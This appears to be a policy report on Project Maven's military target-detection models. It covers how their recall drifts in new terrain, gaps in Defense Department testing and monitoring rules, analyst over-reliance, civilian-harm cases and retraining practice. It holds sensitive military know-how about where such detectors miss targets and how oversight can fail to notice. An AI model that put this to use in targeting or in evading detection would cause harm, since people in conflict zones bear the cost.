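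The manual doesn't define drift or specify how soon is "timely", so two program managers could both comply and end up with very different protection. Suppose one audits recall every three months and the other once a year, and 1,000 tanks pass under the sensors each month. If recall drops from 80% to 60% the day after both managers audit it, the model will miss 200 more tanks a month than before. That adds up to 600 more missed tanks before the first manager's next audit and 2,400 before the second's.

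Even the quarterly plan needs a sample size. In an audit of 50 targets, a model whose true recall has fallen to 65% will still score 70% or better about 28% of the time.

The manual requires criteria for a new test but doesn't specify what they must contain. It could have required every program to state its own minimum recall, the number of targets used in each check and the longest time allowed between checks. There is a fair argument against setting a single minimum for all units, since the recall a unit needs depends on whether its analysts also watch the raw imagery. A minimum that suited every unit would be too low to be useful.

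#### Test images that the developers haven't seen

The manual distinguishes the ordinary test set, which developers and testers share, from an independent one that developers don't get. The shared set may come from the same population as the training images, and high scores on such a set can be misleading, as they were on the MSTAR radar images.

The independent set will share no images with the others. It will represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data, to show how the model handles changing conditions. It may contain synthetic images. If these resemble real ones closely enough, they could help with vehicles that nobody has photographed from above.

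To judge whether a test is adequate, testers may measure how much the test images differ from the training images, or how closely they match the place where the unit will operate. The manual lists both measures as examples and requires neither. Using both helps because a test set of Arctic scenes would differ greatly from desert training images but would be a poor test for a unit going to the Philippines.

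A test set becomes outdated along with the model. If it has no images of jungle, or of a vehicle that the enemy introduced last month, the model can keep passing even if it performs poorly on them in the field. A program must describe how it will maintain the independent test set, but the guidance lists making that set more comprehensive over time among the things that testing "may include". A program could therefore rerun the same test every month, get the same score, and miss the drift.

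#### What the analyst learns

Operational testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's behavior, including outside the conditions in which it should perform as expected. They must also evaluate whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behavior. For example, if testers in an exercise move a detector from sand to snow and analysts keep accepting its output without looking at the raw images, the combination of people and software has failed, regardless of the detector's own score.

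Programs must also prepare model cards, which are short documents about a model's capabilities, limits and measured performance. The cards are for "stakeholders", but the manual doesn't specify whether that includes an analyst in a targeting cell. Test reports follow separate instructions. The manual also doesn't explicitly require programs to warn users when recall falls. An automatic alert might do this, but the manual lists it only as an example of monitoring.

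A one-line notice that the model finds about three in ten tanks in snow would be enough to warn an analyst that an empty screen is weak evidence that no tanks are there. A report that reaches the program office three months later wouldn't help that analyst.

### Advice from the developmental testers and the AI office

The February 2025 guidebook is advice, and describes itself as the testing community's current consensus. It mainly recommends involving testers from the start of development, because engineers keep refining a machine-learning model and each refinement needs evaluation. The guidebook is part of a wider effort to replace a series of separate tests with continuous testing. One aim is to continuously validate fielded systems that learn.

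Continuous testing is the right general approach to drift, but a guidebook can't require a program manager to fund it. Someone has to keep labeling new images. If the contract covers labels only until release, testers will be able to run the software every night but will have no new labels to compare with its output.

The Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's adoption of data and AI, published its own testing frameworks in April 2024. They divide testing into four areas: the model alone, its integration into a larger system, the people who use it, and operational testing. This helps because a drop in performance can begin in any of them. In Ukraine, data was being lost between the model and the screen, and a test of the model alone would not have detected the loss.

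The frameworks are guidance too, but under Manual 5000.101 the office can set policy on how programs define requirements for AI and make them testable. It could use that power to require every detection program to state a recall, a sample size and a checking interval.

In a 2023 study for the Air Force, the National Academies had already recommended that testing continue through design, development, deployment and operations, and that the Air Force appoint a general or senior civilian to champion it. The manual's requirement to keep evaluating systems during operations is consistent with the first recommendation. Monitoring involves several offices, and any of them can assume that another is doing it. The second recommendation addresses this problem, which a manual can't easily solve.

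### What the weapons directive covers

Directive 3000.09 addresses changing conditions most explicitly. Before the department fields certain autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify that a monitoring regime is in place. The regime must identify and address changes in the operating environment, the data inputs and how people use the system if those changes could contribute to failures. Moving a detector from desert to jungle, for example, changes both the environment and the data.

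But most weapons that use a detector as an aid don't need that review. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and exempts some of them, such as certain systems that defend bases against incoming attacks. It doesn't apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected.

The directive sets a more general monitoring duty for all weapons it covers. The service or agency that owns a weapon must watch for changes in design or environment that require more testing, to remain confident that the weapon will avoid unintended engagements and resist interference. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders didn't mean to hit.

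That wording covers false detections much better than missed ones. If a weapon hits a civilian truck that a detector labeled as a missile launcher, that is an unintended engagement, but failing to detect seven out of ten tanks in snow is not. The monitoring clause doesn't mention missed targets, but the directive does call for weapons to work as anticipated in realistic conditions, so testers should look for missed targets before fielding.

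The directive contains no numerical threshold. It has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee autonomy research priorities, including work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It also requires tests to confirm that programmers can quickly adapt a weapon's algorithms to new input data, but this ability is useful only if someone notices that the current algorithm is failing.

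Senior officials have to review an approved autonomous weapon again if a modified version is intended for a substantially different environment, outside the scope of the original approval. Whether a change of region requires a new review therefore depends on how broadly they wrote that approval. A version for the Philippines would fall outside an approval for "arid terrain" but might fall within one for "land operations".

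In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver doesn't remove the directive's separate general monitoring duty, so on paper someone must still monitor a weapon that the department fields in a hurry. Congress has legislated on notification of these waivers, in a provision recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Notification would show that a weapon had skipped the review, but not how well its detector works.

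#### Whether Maven counts as a weapon

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons with software that identifies potential targets or cues them to an operator, which seems to describe Maven. But the directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapon systems, so it doesn't apply to Maven if Maven is intelligence software that passes information to separate weapons.

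The legal duties for the same detector could therefore depend on where it is used. On an armed drone, it would be part of a weapon, and the directive would require the owning service to monitor it. On an analyst's screen in North Carolina, it might fall outside the directive, even if the analyst's next step was to send a target to a rocket launcher. Manual 5000.101 defines AI-enabled systems more broadly and would fit Maven better in both settings.

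CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses whether a kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, should itself count as a weapon system. That would require a new definition in regulation. The change would make sense for drift because a missed tank or a wrong label has the same effect on a strike whether the model runs on the drone or in a data center.

### The 2026 rewrite of the directive

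Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the directive in 2012, and the January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on June 5. It ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July and recommended tighter definitions. The duties described above come from the 2023 text, and a revision could change any of them.

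The 2023 text was due for some updating anyway, because it refers programs to the manual for the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the department's old process for setting requirements. A new process replaced that policy in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. A yearly review of the directive could keep such references current, but it wouldn't check any model the department is using.

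The presidential memorandum also calls for standard methods of testing and evaluating "high-security AI systems", according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Those methods could provide the common measures that existing rules lack. Whether they would apply to Maven's detectors depends on what counts as high-security.

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth objecting to a hurried rewrite of the directive. He warned that weaker safeguards could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might provoke such an incident so that a host country would close its bases to American forces. Much of his letter is about weapons, but he also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from targeting recommendations made by decision-support software. That question applies to Maven, which the current directive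 may not cover. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that officials were hurrying to meet the 90-day mandate.

### Fewer testers and faster deployment

In May 2025, less than six months after the testing manual took effect, Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink from about 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. In his memo, he described the cut as a way to remove redundant work and get weapons to troops sooner.

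The office doesn't run most tests itself, so the order didn't change the duties of the services' test agencies or the program managers. The order matters for drift because the office must set the department's standards for data collection and monitoring after fielding. Those standards could fill the gaps in the manual, but the office now has about half as many people to write them and check whether programs comply.

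In January 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, increased the pressure for speed with a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). The strategy set up seven priority projects, including one to find, test and expand new ways of fighting with AI. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes it as removing "bureaucratic barriers" and requiring monthly reports to the deputy secretary on the projects' progress. The department's testing manual sets no interval for reporting a fielded model's accuracy.

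The strategy also called for the newest commercial models to be available for military use within 30 days of their public release. This applies mainly to products such as language models. It affects Maven's detectors less because vendors build and retrain them for the military and don't release them to the public. Still, a new language model could summarize detections or help rank them, and its mistakes would then reach the same users. Manual 5000.101, the department's main manual on operational testing of AI, excludes generative AI until suitable test procedures mature, so it has no procedure for testing the models on the 30-day schedule.

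In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered a team drawn from several offices to assess the department's AI models and write a common assessment framework. That framework could require the figures that the manual leaves to each program. A Senate committee has since approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons for the next act, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but these aren't law.

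Another Senate provision would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This could put testing closer to the people who want the weapons. Under Project Agincourt, which Hegseth launched by memo on September 30, 2026, the Pentagon is preparing a similar command and a buying process built around rapid testing and fielding. The Army issued guidance the next day to speed up several kinds of autonomous equipment, including systems for reconnaissance and target acquisition, by fiscal 2028.

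A command that both tests and fields equipment could run a new test sooner after a soldier complains, which would help with drift. But it would be judging equipment it had orders to field quickly, so it would have more reason than an independent tester to accept a small sample or leave out snowy images.

#### The argument over speed

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine says that faster warfare and adversaries' advances in AI may force the United States to adopt fully autonomous systems. It anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them.

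Drift gives the department another good argument for approving retrained models quickly. Slow approval leaves soldiers with the old detector, which may be the more dangerous one. Critics who treat any delay as safe overlook this risk. For example, if the old model finds 30% of tanks in snow and a retrained version finds 60%, soldiers keep using the worse model until the new one is approved.

Nobody knows whether an update is better without testing it. Suppose retraining raises a model's recall for tanks in snow from 30% to 60% but lowers its recall in desert from 80% to 50%. Overall recall would rise from 35% to 59% for a unit with 90% of its targets in snow, but fall from 75% to 51% for a unit with 90% of its targets in desert. The first unit should get the update immediately, and the second should keep the old model. Testers could learn this within hours by running both versions on stored,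 labeled images from each place.

Manual 5000.101 requires testing to keep pace with the model's development and testers to automate as much of it as they can. The slow part is collecting and labeling images from a new region. A program could begin that work before the unit deploys, so the need for speed is a poor reason to go without a test set.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. But human review does little to catch targets the AI misses. It might also catch fewer false detections if AI began to initiate actions, which the doctrine anticipates.

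### Whether anyone monitors Maven this way

The best evidence would be a series of dated recall figures for the same Maven model in each region, with the number of targets used to calculate each figure. No public account of Maven includes such a series, describes a trigger for retesting, or reports a drop in accuracy that led to a formal new test.

The figure for tanks in snow shows that someone has measured the models at times. But that figure and the scores from Ukraine both predate the manual, so neither can show that Maven complies with it. The early failures in Somalia and the Philippines also predate the manual, so they didn't breach its monitoring rules. The manual sets no date by which systems already in the field must have a monitoring plan.

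Official oversight has mostly not examined how models perform after fielding. In 2022, the department's inspector general reviewed how officials monitored and managed Maven's contracts, but a contractor can deliver every model on time and within budget without anyone checking how those models perform in snow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has focused its military AI work on strategy, inventories and guidance for buyers. The operational test office's annual reports would be a natural place for monitoring results, though details of where a detector fails would probably stay in a classified version.

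Secrecy makes the missing evidence hard to interpret. Maven is exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests, as Kraus reported, and publishing the conditions in which its models miss tanks could help an enemy. The program may well have a detailed monitoring plan, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone has carried it out since the last move to a new region.

The department could reduce that uncertainty without revealing any weakness by publishing whether Maven has a monitoring plan, how often it audits recall, and how many times in the past year the results triggered a new test. Congress could then check whether anyone is monitoring the system, and the disclosure would give an adversary very little information.

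## How analysts and operators noticed degraded performance, and what they missed

No monitoring results for Maven are public, so most of what outsiders know about its failures comes from user complaints. Users catch some faults within minutes and never catch others, depending mostly on whether the fault puts something wrong on the screen.

### The operators who unplugged it in Somalia

The special operators at Baledogle, Somalia, were among the first people to use Maven's algorithms in the field. They found the software useless and disconnected it. Manson writes in her book that it "may as well have been in a closet", a line Kraus quotes in his review. In her NPR interview, carried by Texas Public Radio, she described the users' reaction as "fury". They could judge the software without ground truth, because anyone who watches drone video for a living can see when a box labeled "person" is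 around a tree.

Some of the trouble was in the display, including the flickering boxes and the choice of how to mark an object. A box leaves the person inside it visible, while a solid blob could hide their shoulder and anything carried on it, possibly a weapon. Manson told Hendrix that the algorithms also fit badly with the site's older computer systems. When an operator calls software useless, developers still have to find out whether the fault is in the model, the display or the installation.

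The Maven team responded by sending experienced drone analysts to work with the operators. Manson described one such person to Hendrix and several to NPR, so the number isn't clear. She told Hendrix that the specialist worked alongside the analysts as effectively free labor, persuaded them to try the algorithms again, and helped adjust how they used them. Opinions began to change after an algorithm found the man hiding in the bushes. Until then, even the person supposed to be selling Maven to the unit had thought it would never work.

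Unplugging the software was reasonable. If a model draws 300 false boxes an hour and each takes five seconds to dismiss, an analyst loses 25 minutes of every hour. The operators had also judged the model's precision fairly accurately, since by Kraus's account most of its detections were wrong. But they had learned almost nothing about its recall, the share of real targets it found. Once it was unplugged, the unit lost whatever the model would have found, and the developers stopped getting corrected examples from the place where they most needed them.

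Unfamiliar terrain may explain less of this failure than one would expect. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, reports that Maven's models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia (Shabibi, 2026). If so, the models performed badly in the same country where their first training footage was recorded.

Officials described the problems more mildly at the time. In May 2018 Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, Maven's deputy chief, compared a newly fielded algorithm to a young airman on the first day of work, who might make "a few silly mistakes at first". He did not mention anyone disconnecting the software in the remarks reported by C4ISRNET, a military technology publication. That detail became widely known only when Manson's book came out eight years later.

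### What a user could do about a bad box

Floyd described several controls that gave users options short of turning the algorithm off. One was a button labeled "train AI". If the algorithm marked a palm tree as a person, the analyst could press the button, and the software would save the video frames before and after that moment. The frames then went to people who corrected the labels, and on to the developers for retraining.

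The button depends on someone seeing the mistake, so it suits false detections much better than missed ones. It could still help a little with misses, because labelers who go through the saved frames might mark a man whom both the model and the analyst had overlooked. But the frames come from moments when something looked wrong. If the model misses every vehicle in an hour of video and no one notices, nobody will press the button and that hour won't be relabeled.

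Counting how often analysts press the button to report a mistake wouldn't give a reliable error rate. Reporting takes effort, and a tired analyst may report only one mistake in ten. If errors double and the analyst starts reporting one in thirty, the number of reports falls by a third even though the model has gotten worse.

Another control, which Floyd called a "slide rule" of confidence, sets the display threshold. Some operators might want to see only detections that the algorithm scored at 80% or higher. Others might lower the threshold to 20%, because the extra boxes could include things a person wouldn't normally notice. An analyst can change the setting within seconds and without help from a developer.

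Floyd also wanted operators to choose the algorithm for each mission, since one tailored to one part of the world wouldn't be perfect in another. That would be a sensible way to handle a sudden change of region, provided operators know what each algorithm was trained on. It would help if the menu listed the terrain, season and sensor for each algorithm, not just a version number.

When none of these controls could fix a fault, users had to tell the developers, and how well that worked depended on how near the developers were.

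### What the 18th Airborne Corps exercises added

In the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, developers were often in the same room as users. Probasco watched company engineers work beside soldiers and marines, teaching them the system and collecting complaints about it. Some engineers also deployed abroad with the corps. The work ran in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback, timed to match regular exercises. Soldiers weren't the only check, because a contractor, MORSE Corporation, also ran continuous testing.

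In Probasco's account, soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and told the developers. The algorithm still worked, but the soldiers knew it could do better, and they worked with the developers to improve it across different weather. Operators also deliberately switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling. Probasco calls this "justified skepticism", in contrast to the blanket doubts some soldiers had at the start.

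Switching off a single algorithm is better than disconnecting everything, because the maps, messages and other algorithms keep working and the engineer who can fix the fault hears about it that day. In Somalia, users had given up on the software and had to be won back.

Exercises also make misses easier to notice, since someone knows where the practice targets are. Probasco doesn't say whether this is how the soldiers spotted the weather problem. Her interviewees gave no accuracy figures, dates or count of how often operators disabled an algorithm, and they couldn't have told her about drops in performance that nobody noticed.

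Knowing where to expect Russian tanks may have helped the American targeting cell in Europe notice its models' failures in the first weeks of the war in Ukraine. According to Bateman and Manson, the cell quickly realized that the models weren't adapted to snow or tanks, and its staff called Microsoft and Amazon to demand better ones. The developers retrained the models on the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. Everyone knew that column was there, so staff would have noticed if the models detected few tanks on that road. They could have missed the same failure over an unwatched forest.

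### A fault that leaves no mark on the screen

Some drops in accuracy are almost invisible to an analyst who checks only the boxes the model draws. A hypothetical model, for example, might look for 100 tanks in desert and later for 100 tanks in snow.

| | Desert | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks present | 100 | 100 |
| Correct boxes | 80 | 30 |
| False boxes | 20 | 8 |
| Precision | 80% | 79% |
| Missed tanks | 20 | 70 |
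| Recall | 80% | 30% |

In both places, about four boxes in five are right, so the analyst who confirms and rejects them has no reason to press a correction button more often. But the number of missed tanks has risen from 20 to 70. Even a careful record of rejected boxes wouldn't reveal this increase, because precision has moved by one point and the margin of error on 38 boxes is about 13 points.

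The number of boxes has dropped from 100 to 38, but the analyst may well take that to mean there are fewer tanks. The drop also makes the analyst's work easier, and people seldom complain about that.

Nearly the reverse happened in Somalia, where the model marked too much and its users objected strongly. A model that marks too little irritates users much less, though it may be more dangerous to a unit that relies on it.

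Analysts can check for missed targets by lowering the confidence slider. Suppose the analyst in the snow lowers it from 80% to 20%, and the screen now shows 115 boxes, 55 of them on tanks. That is 25 more tanks and 52 more false boxes than before. There may be too many false boxes to keep using the lower setting, but the added tanks show that the old one was hiding targets. Another 45 tanks still have no box, and this check doesn't reveal them.

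Missed targets only come to light through another source. Suppose a scout who hasn't seen the model's output reports ten tanks. In the desert, about eight of them should have boxes. If only three do, something has almost certainly changed, because a model with 80% recall would find three or fewer of ten less than once in a thousand times. Ten tanks in one parked column would be much weaker evidence. Measuring the new recall would still take a proper audit, but a unit could do this check with reports it already receives.

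### People miss things too

Human observers are a poor standard for judging a model's accuracy because they miss things too. Manson told Bateman that before Maven, five people might stare at a drone feed all day and still miss a lot. In the two best-known cases, the software spotted the man in the bushes and the farmer in the field before people did. US forces called off the strike near the farmer in time, but Manson's account doesn't make clear whether they did so because of the software's detection or the people's later one. Floyd said in 2018 that algorithms in the field had "a couple of times already" picked up things the human eye missed.

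These anecdotes all favor the algorithm. A project officer has more reason to remember and record the cases where the algorithm found a man before the analysts did than the cases where the analysts found him first. A fair comparison would require counting both kinds of case over the same video.

That count would have another use. Imagine that analysts search some images without seeing any boxes and find 60 tanks. The model finds 40 real tanks in the same images, and 20 tanks are on both lists. The model has found 20 of the analysts' 60, so its recall is about a third. The analysts have found 20 of the model's 40, so theirs is about a half. Together they have found 80 different tanks, and the likely total is:

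60 × 40 / 20 = 120

Both searches therefore missed about 40 tanks. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to count fish. The method assumes that the two searches miss tanks independently. If both tend to miss the ones under trees, the real total is higher than 120. The method also fails completely if analysts look at the boxes first, which is how people normally use Maven.

### Barisha, 2019

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), published by The Intercept with Airwars, opens with a strike in Syria that illustrates the difference between finding an object and knowing what it means.

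In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most surveillance was on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle about 300 meters away that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. A third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. He later told NPR that the three were friends driving home after a day's work at an olive press.

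The US military rejected Barakat's claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but has never released the results. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, through Manson's book, after six years of argument over the men's deaths.

Even if Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. A test would count that detection as a success, and it would improve both recall and precision. The mistake in that account was judging the vehicle to be a threat, a decision the published accounts attribute to the commander. They don't establish what else he knew, or whether he would have attacked without the detection, so Shabibi's phrase "AI-powered attack" goes further than the evidence. The strike is fairly good evidence that people watching a raid can overlook a car, but it isn't evidence of drift.

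Better detection also gives people more of these judgments to make. Suppose 100 vehicles pass near a series of raids, and 10 of them are hostile. A detector with 50% recall finds 5 hostile vehicles and 45 harmless ones, while one with 90% recall finds 9 and 81. Commanders learn of four more real threats, but they must also recognize 36 more vehicles as harmless, at night and in the middle of a fight. If they judge them no better than before, the improved detector may lead to more civilian deaths.

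### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Shabibi's investigation, published in November 2026, also looks at American strikes in Somalia after Maven reached Baledogle in December 2017, and finds no evidence that the AI reduced harm to civilians. According to Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an online summary of the investigation, Airwars data show that both strikes and civilian deaths rose after Maven's introduction, partly because of policy changes.

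Those changes make it very hard to isolate any effect of Maven. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement that attackers be nearly certain they wouldn't hurt civilians. The White House wouldn't confirm this, but Donald Bolduc, the retired general who then led special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for targeting people had changed dramatically. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) adds that the new rules let lower-ranking commanders authorize strikes without White House approval.

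The number of strikes was also rising before Maven arrived. A November 2017 update on the Airwars site lists a record 29 strikes that year, compared with 14 a year under President Obama. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, that increase would have doubled civilian deaths even without AI.

People also disagree on the number of deaths. Just Security's *What Counts As Sufficient Transparency on Civilian Casualties in Somalia* (2020) reports that in April 2019 US Africa Command acknowledged two civilian casualties in 110 airstrikes over two years. Amnesty International investigated nine strikes and concluded that American forces had killed 21 civilians and injured 11 in them. Experts told The Intercept that under looser targeting rules the military may now count more dead civilians as combatants, which could widen the gap.

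The operators unplugged Maven soon after it arrived, so some of the strikes after December 2017 may not have used it, which further weakens the comparison. A convincing study would compare strikes that used Maven's detections with strikes in the same months that didn't, but nobody outside the military knows which strikes used them.

So deaths did rise when the military implemented AI, as the headline says, but the evidence that AI caused the rise is weak. The analysis casts more doubt on the opposite claim, that better detection was already saving civilians. Kraus quotes a Maven team member who argued that ten Afghans killed in a drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul would have lived if the project hadn't been delayed. The Somali record doesn't support that confidence, though too much changed at once for it to disprove the claim either.

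### "Accept, accept, accept"

The developers thought the analysts in Somalia trusted the software too little. Manson later heard about the opposite problem from an army artillery targeter, who told her that he had started out skeptical of Maven, came around to it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. He had little insight into why the machine had flagged them, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026).

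His clicking doesn't prove that he was wrong. If the boxes were good that day, accepting them all was the correct answer. The trouble is that he would probably have done the same on a bad day, and his clicks would have hidden the difference from anyone who used them to monitor the model. Let p be the model's true precision and c the share of false boxes that the analyst rejects, and assume that the analyst never rejects a correct box. The precision in the log is then:

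logged precision = 1 − c × (1 − p)

Suppose a model's true precision falls from 80% to 50%. If the analyst rejects half of all false boxes, the precision recorded in the log falls from 90% to 75%, which is still noticeable. If the analyst rejects only one false box in ten, logged precision falls from 98% to 95%, which looks like ordinary variation. If the analyst accepts every box, logged precision stays at 100% however the model performs.

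Faster targeting also leaves less time to check each target. According to Manson's figures, reported by GZERO Media, the Maven Smart System could handle about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterward. The language models speed up other steps in targeting but don't find targets in images. A team with 50 staff-hours a day for checking would have three minutes per target at 1,000 targets and 36 seconds at 5,000.

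People also no longer check at some of the steps where they once did. Manson, whose reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024, told Hendrix that the developers of the Maven Smart System counted six points in their decision cycle where a human was present. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. A mistake that an analyst would once have caught at an earlier step might now reach the commander.

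Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-management programs, has suggested keeping AI to narrow uses so that operators retain a sense of what the results should look like. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives an example from an attack-planning experiment in which an algorithm produced a plan in 10 seconds, compared with 16 minutes for a person. Some of the algorithm's plans used infrared-guided weapons under cloud, an error an experienced officer would spot at once. Cropsey's advice should work about as well for false detections, since an analyst knows what a tank looks like, but less well for missed ones, because few people have a strong sense of how many tanks to expect in a given area.

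### Experiments with imperfect aids

Manson asked on the Carnegie podcast whether a soldier short of time would "second-guess the machine first" or themselves. Psychologists have tested versions of that question for decades, and the answer depends on what people have seen an automated aid do and what they know about it.

People can be too quick to reject an aid that would help them. In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002), Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues ran three experiments in which nearly 275 students looked for camouflaged soldiers in pictures of terrain. The students tended to rely on themselves. They rated automated aids above human ones, but in practice were more likely to neglect the automated aids. Dzindolet and colleagues think people expect machines to be perfect and so react badly to their errors.

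A follow-up, *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), describes a pattern similar to what happened at Baledogle. Participants initially trusted the aid. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one, unless the experimenters explained why it might err. The explanation restored trust, but it also increased reliance on aids that didn't warrant it. The specialists Maven sent to Somalia may have had both effects, since a friendly expert who explains away a model's odd mistakes can restore users' trust whether or not the model is good.

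Boxes also change where people look. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999), in *Target Cuing in Visual Search*, asked participants to find targets hidden in terrain while a display pointed them toward some of them. The cues helped people detect the targets they were expecting but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. So an analyst with 38 boxes to check may be less likely to notice the other 70 tanks in the snow than an analyst with no boxes.

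People's reliance on AI also depends on how familiar they are with it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with advice from either a human or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make soldiers trust AI more than they would with no course.

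Telling people how reliable an aid is seems to help them use it. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 participants decide whether to shoot at simulated soldiers. The aid recognized friendly soldiers by their transponders and answered "unknown" for everyone else, which could mean an enemy or a friendly soldier whose transponder had failed. The aid's reliability varied, and only half of the participants were told the current level. Those who were told adjusted their decisions to it more appropriately than those who had to work it out themselves.

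None of these studies followed analysts through weeks of drone video while a detector's recall fell, so their results can't be used to predict how many tanks a real targeting cell would miss. But "unknown" resembles an empty Maven screen, and disclosing the model's recall should matter there too. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a scene contains a tank, and the model draws no box. If the model's recall is 80%, the chance of a tank falls to about 17%, and moving on to the next image may be reasonable. If snow has cut the recall to 30%, the chance is still about 41%, and somebody should search the image by eye.

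## How degraded models were retrained and put back into use

A detector that misses tanks in snow usually has to be retrained on images of tanks in snow. People collect images from the new place and label the objects in them. Engineers retrain the network, testers try it on images left out of the training, and the unit installs the new version and watches for the next drop in performance. Bharat Patel, product lead for Project Linchpin, the Army's shared production line for AI models, described the same loop in DefenseScoop's *Project Linchpin aims to set Army on sustainable path toward integrating AI* (2023). The training run may take only a night, and most of the delay comes from the other steps.

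Maven's team began with several years of drone video that it couldn't use. Manson told The Wire China that the recordings were sitting in cupboards and wouldn't work with current systems, so the team had to persuade other groups to let it gather new footage, including video from helicopters. Most footage is also of little use for training. DefenseScoop notes that a model may need only a fraction of many hours of video, and that finding the useful part takes a lot of manual work.

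The next step is to label images, and training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labeled ones, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At a minute per image, that is 167 hours, or about one working day for a team of 20. Retraining a degraded model can take far fewer images, because engineers start from the old model's weights. Training then requires specialized processors. Allen writes that the department's ordinary computers were practically useless for it, and that Maven had to build its own clusters from scratch.

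The test of a retrained model should use images from both the old region and the new one, taken on different flights from the training images. Neighboring video frames are almost identical, so if a model trained on one frame gets the next one right, that is mostly evidence that it memorized the scene. The fairest comparison is to run the old and retrained versions on the same targets and count the disagreements. Suppose the old version finds 80 of 100 desert tanks, and the retrained one finds 74 because it misses nine that the old one found and finds three that the old one missed. That difference could be luck, since 12 coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 15% of the time. With 400 tanks and the same rates, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

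Maven's first models were fairly easy to install in one respect, because they ran on the computers that received the drones' video and not on the drones. But Manson told Hendrix that the team did not yet have cloud computing, and that getting algorithms onto the existing machines required many cybersecurity safeguards and internal checks. A model that runs on a drone or an underwater vehicle also has to fit a small onboard processor.

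Maven's team saved time by overlapping the steps. Allen says that labeling, computing, algorithm development and user feedback ran in parallel, and that users received early versions before the training set was finished.

### Six updates in the first days

In a December 2017 Defense One article carried by Government Executive, Shanahan, Maven's first director, described the team's first repairs. The team had trained its algorithms on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East. The place where it deployed them had more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that hadn't appeared in some of the training videos. Shanahan said the algorithms still worked, but the place was "just different enough" that the first five days of a deployment were for refining them.

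The team updated the algorithm six times in about eight days. The share of objects it identified correctly rose from about 60% a few days into the trial to about 80% after just over a week. These are the best before-and-after figures for any Maven repair, but they are weak evidence of how much the updates helped. There is no figure for the first day, so the 60% may already include the effect of an update or two. Shanahan also didn't say whether the team tested both versions on the same video. If the later video was easier, showing an open road instead of a crowded village, for example, that accounts for some of the improvement. If the team tested the later version on scenes it had just used to correct the algorithm, some of the improvement came from the algorithm memorizing those scenes.

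Floyd, Maven's deputy chief, gave a similar account in May 2018. C4ISRNET reported him as saying that staff retrained the first algorithm six times in five days in Africa Command, whereas the Defense One article places the trial at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. He and Shanahan were probably describing the same six updates. Africa would fit Shanahan's remarks better, since he was explaining why training footage from the Middle East hadn't matched, and it would also fit Manson's account of the early algorithms going to Baledogle, Somalia. If that is right, the 80% figure describes software that its users unplugged.

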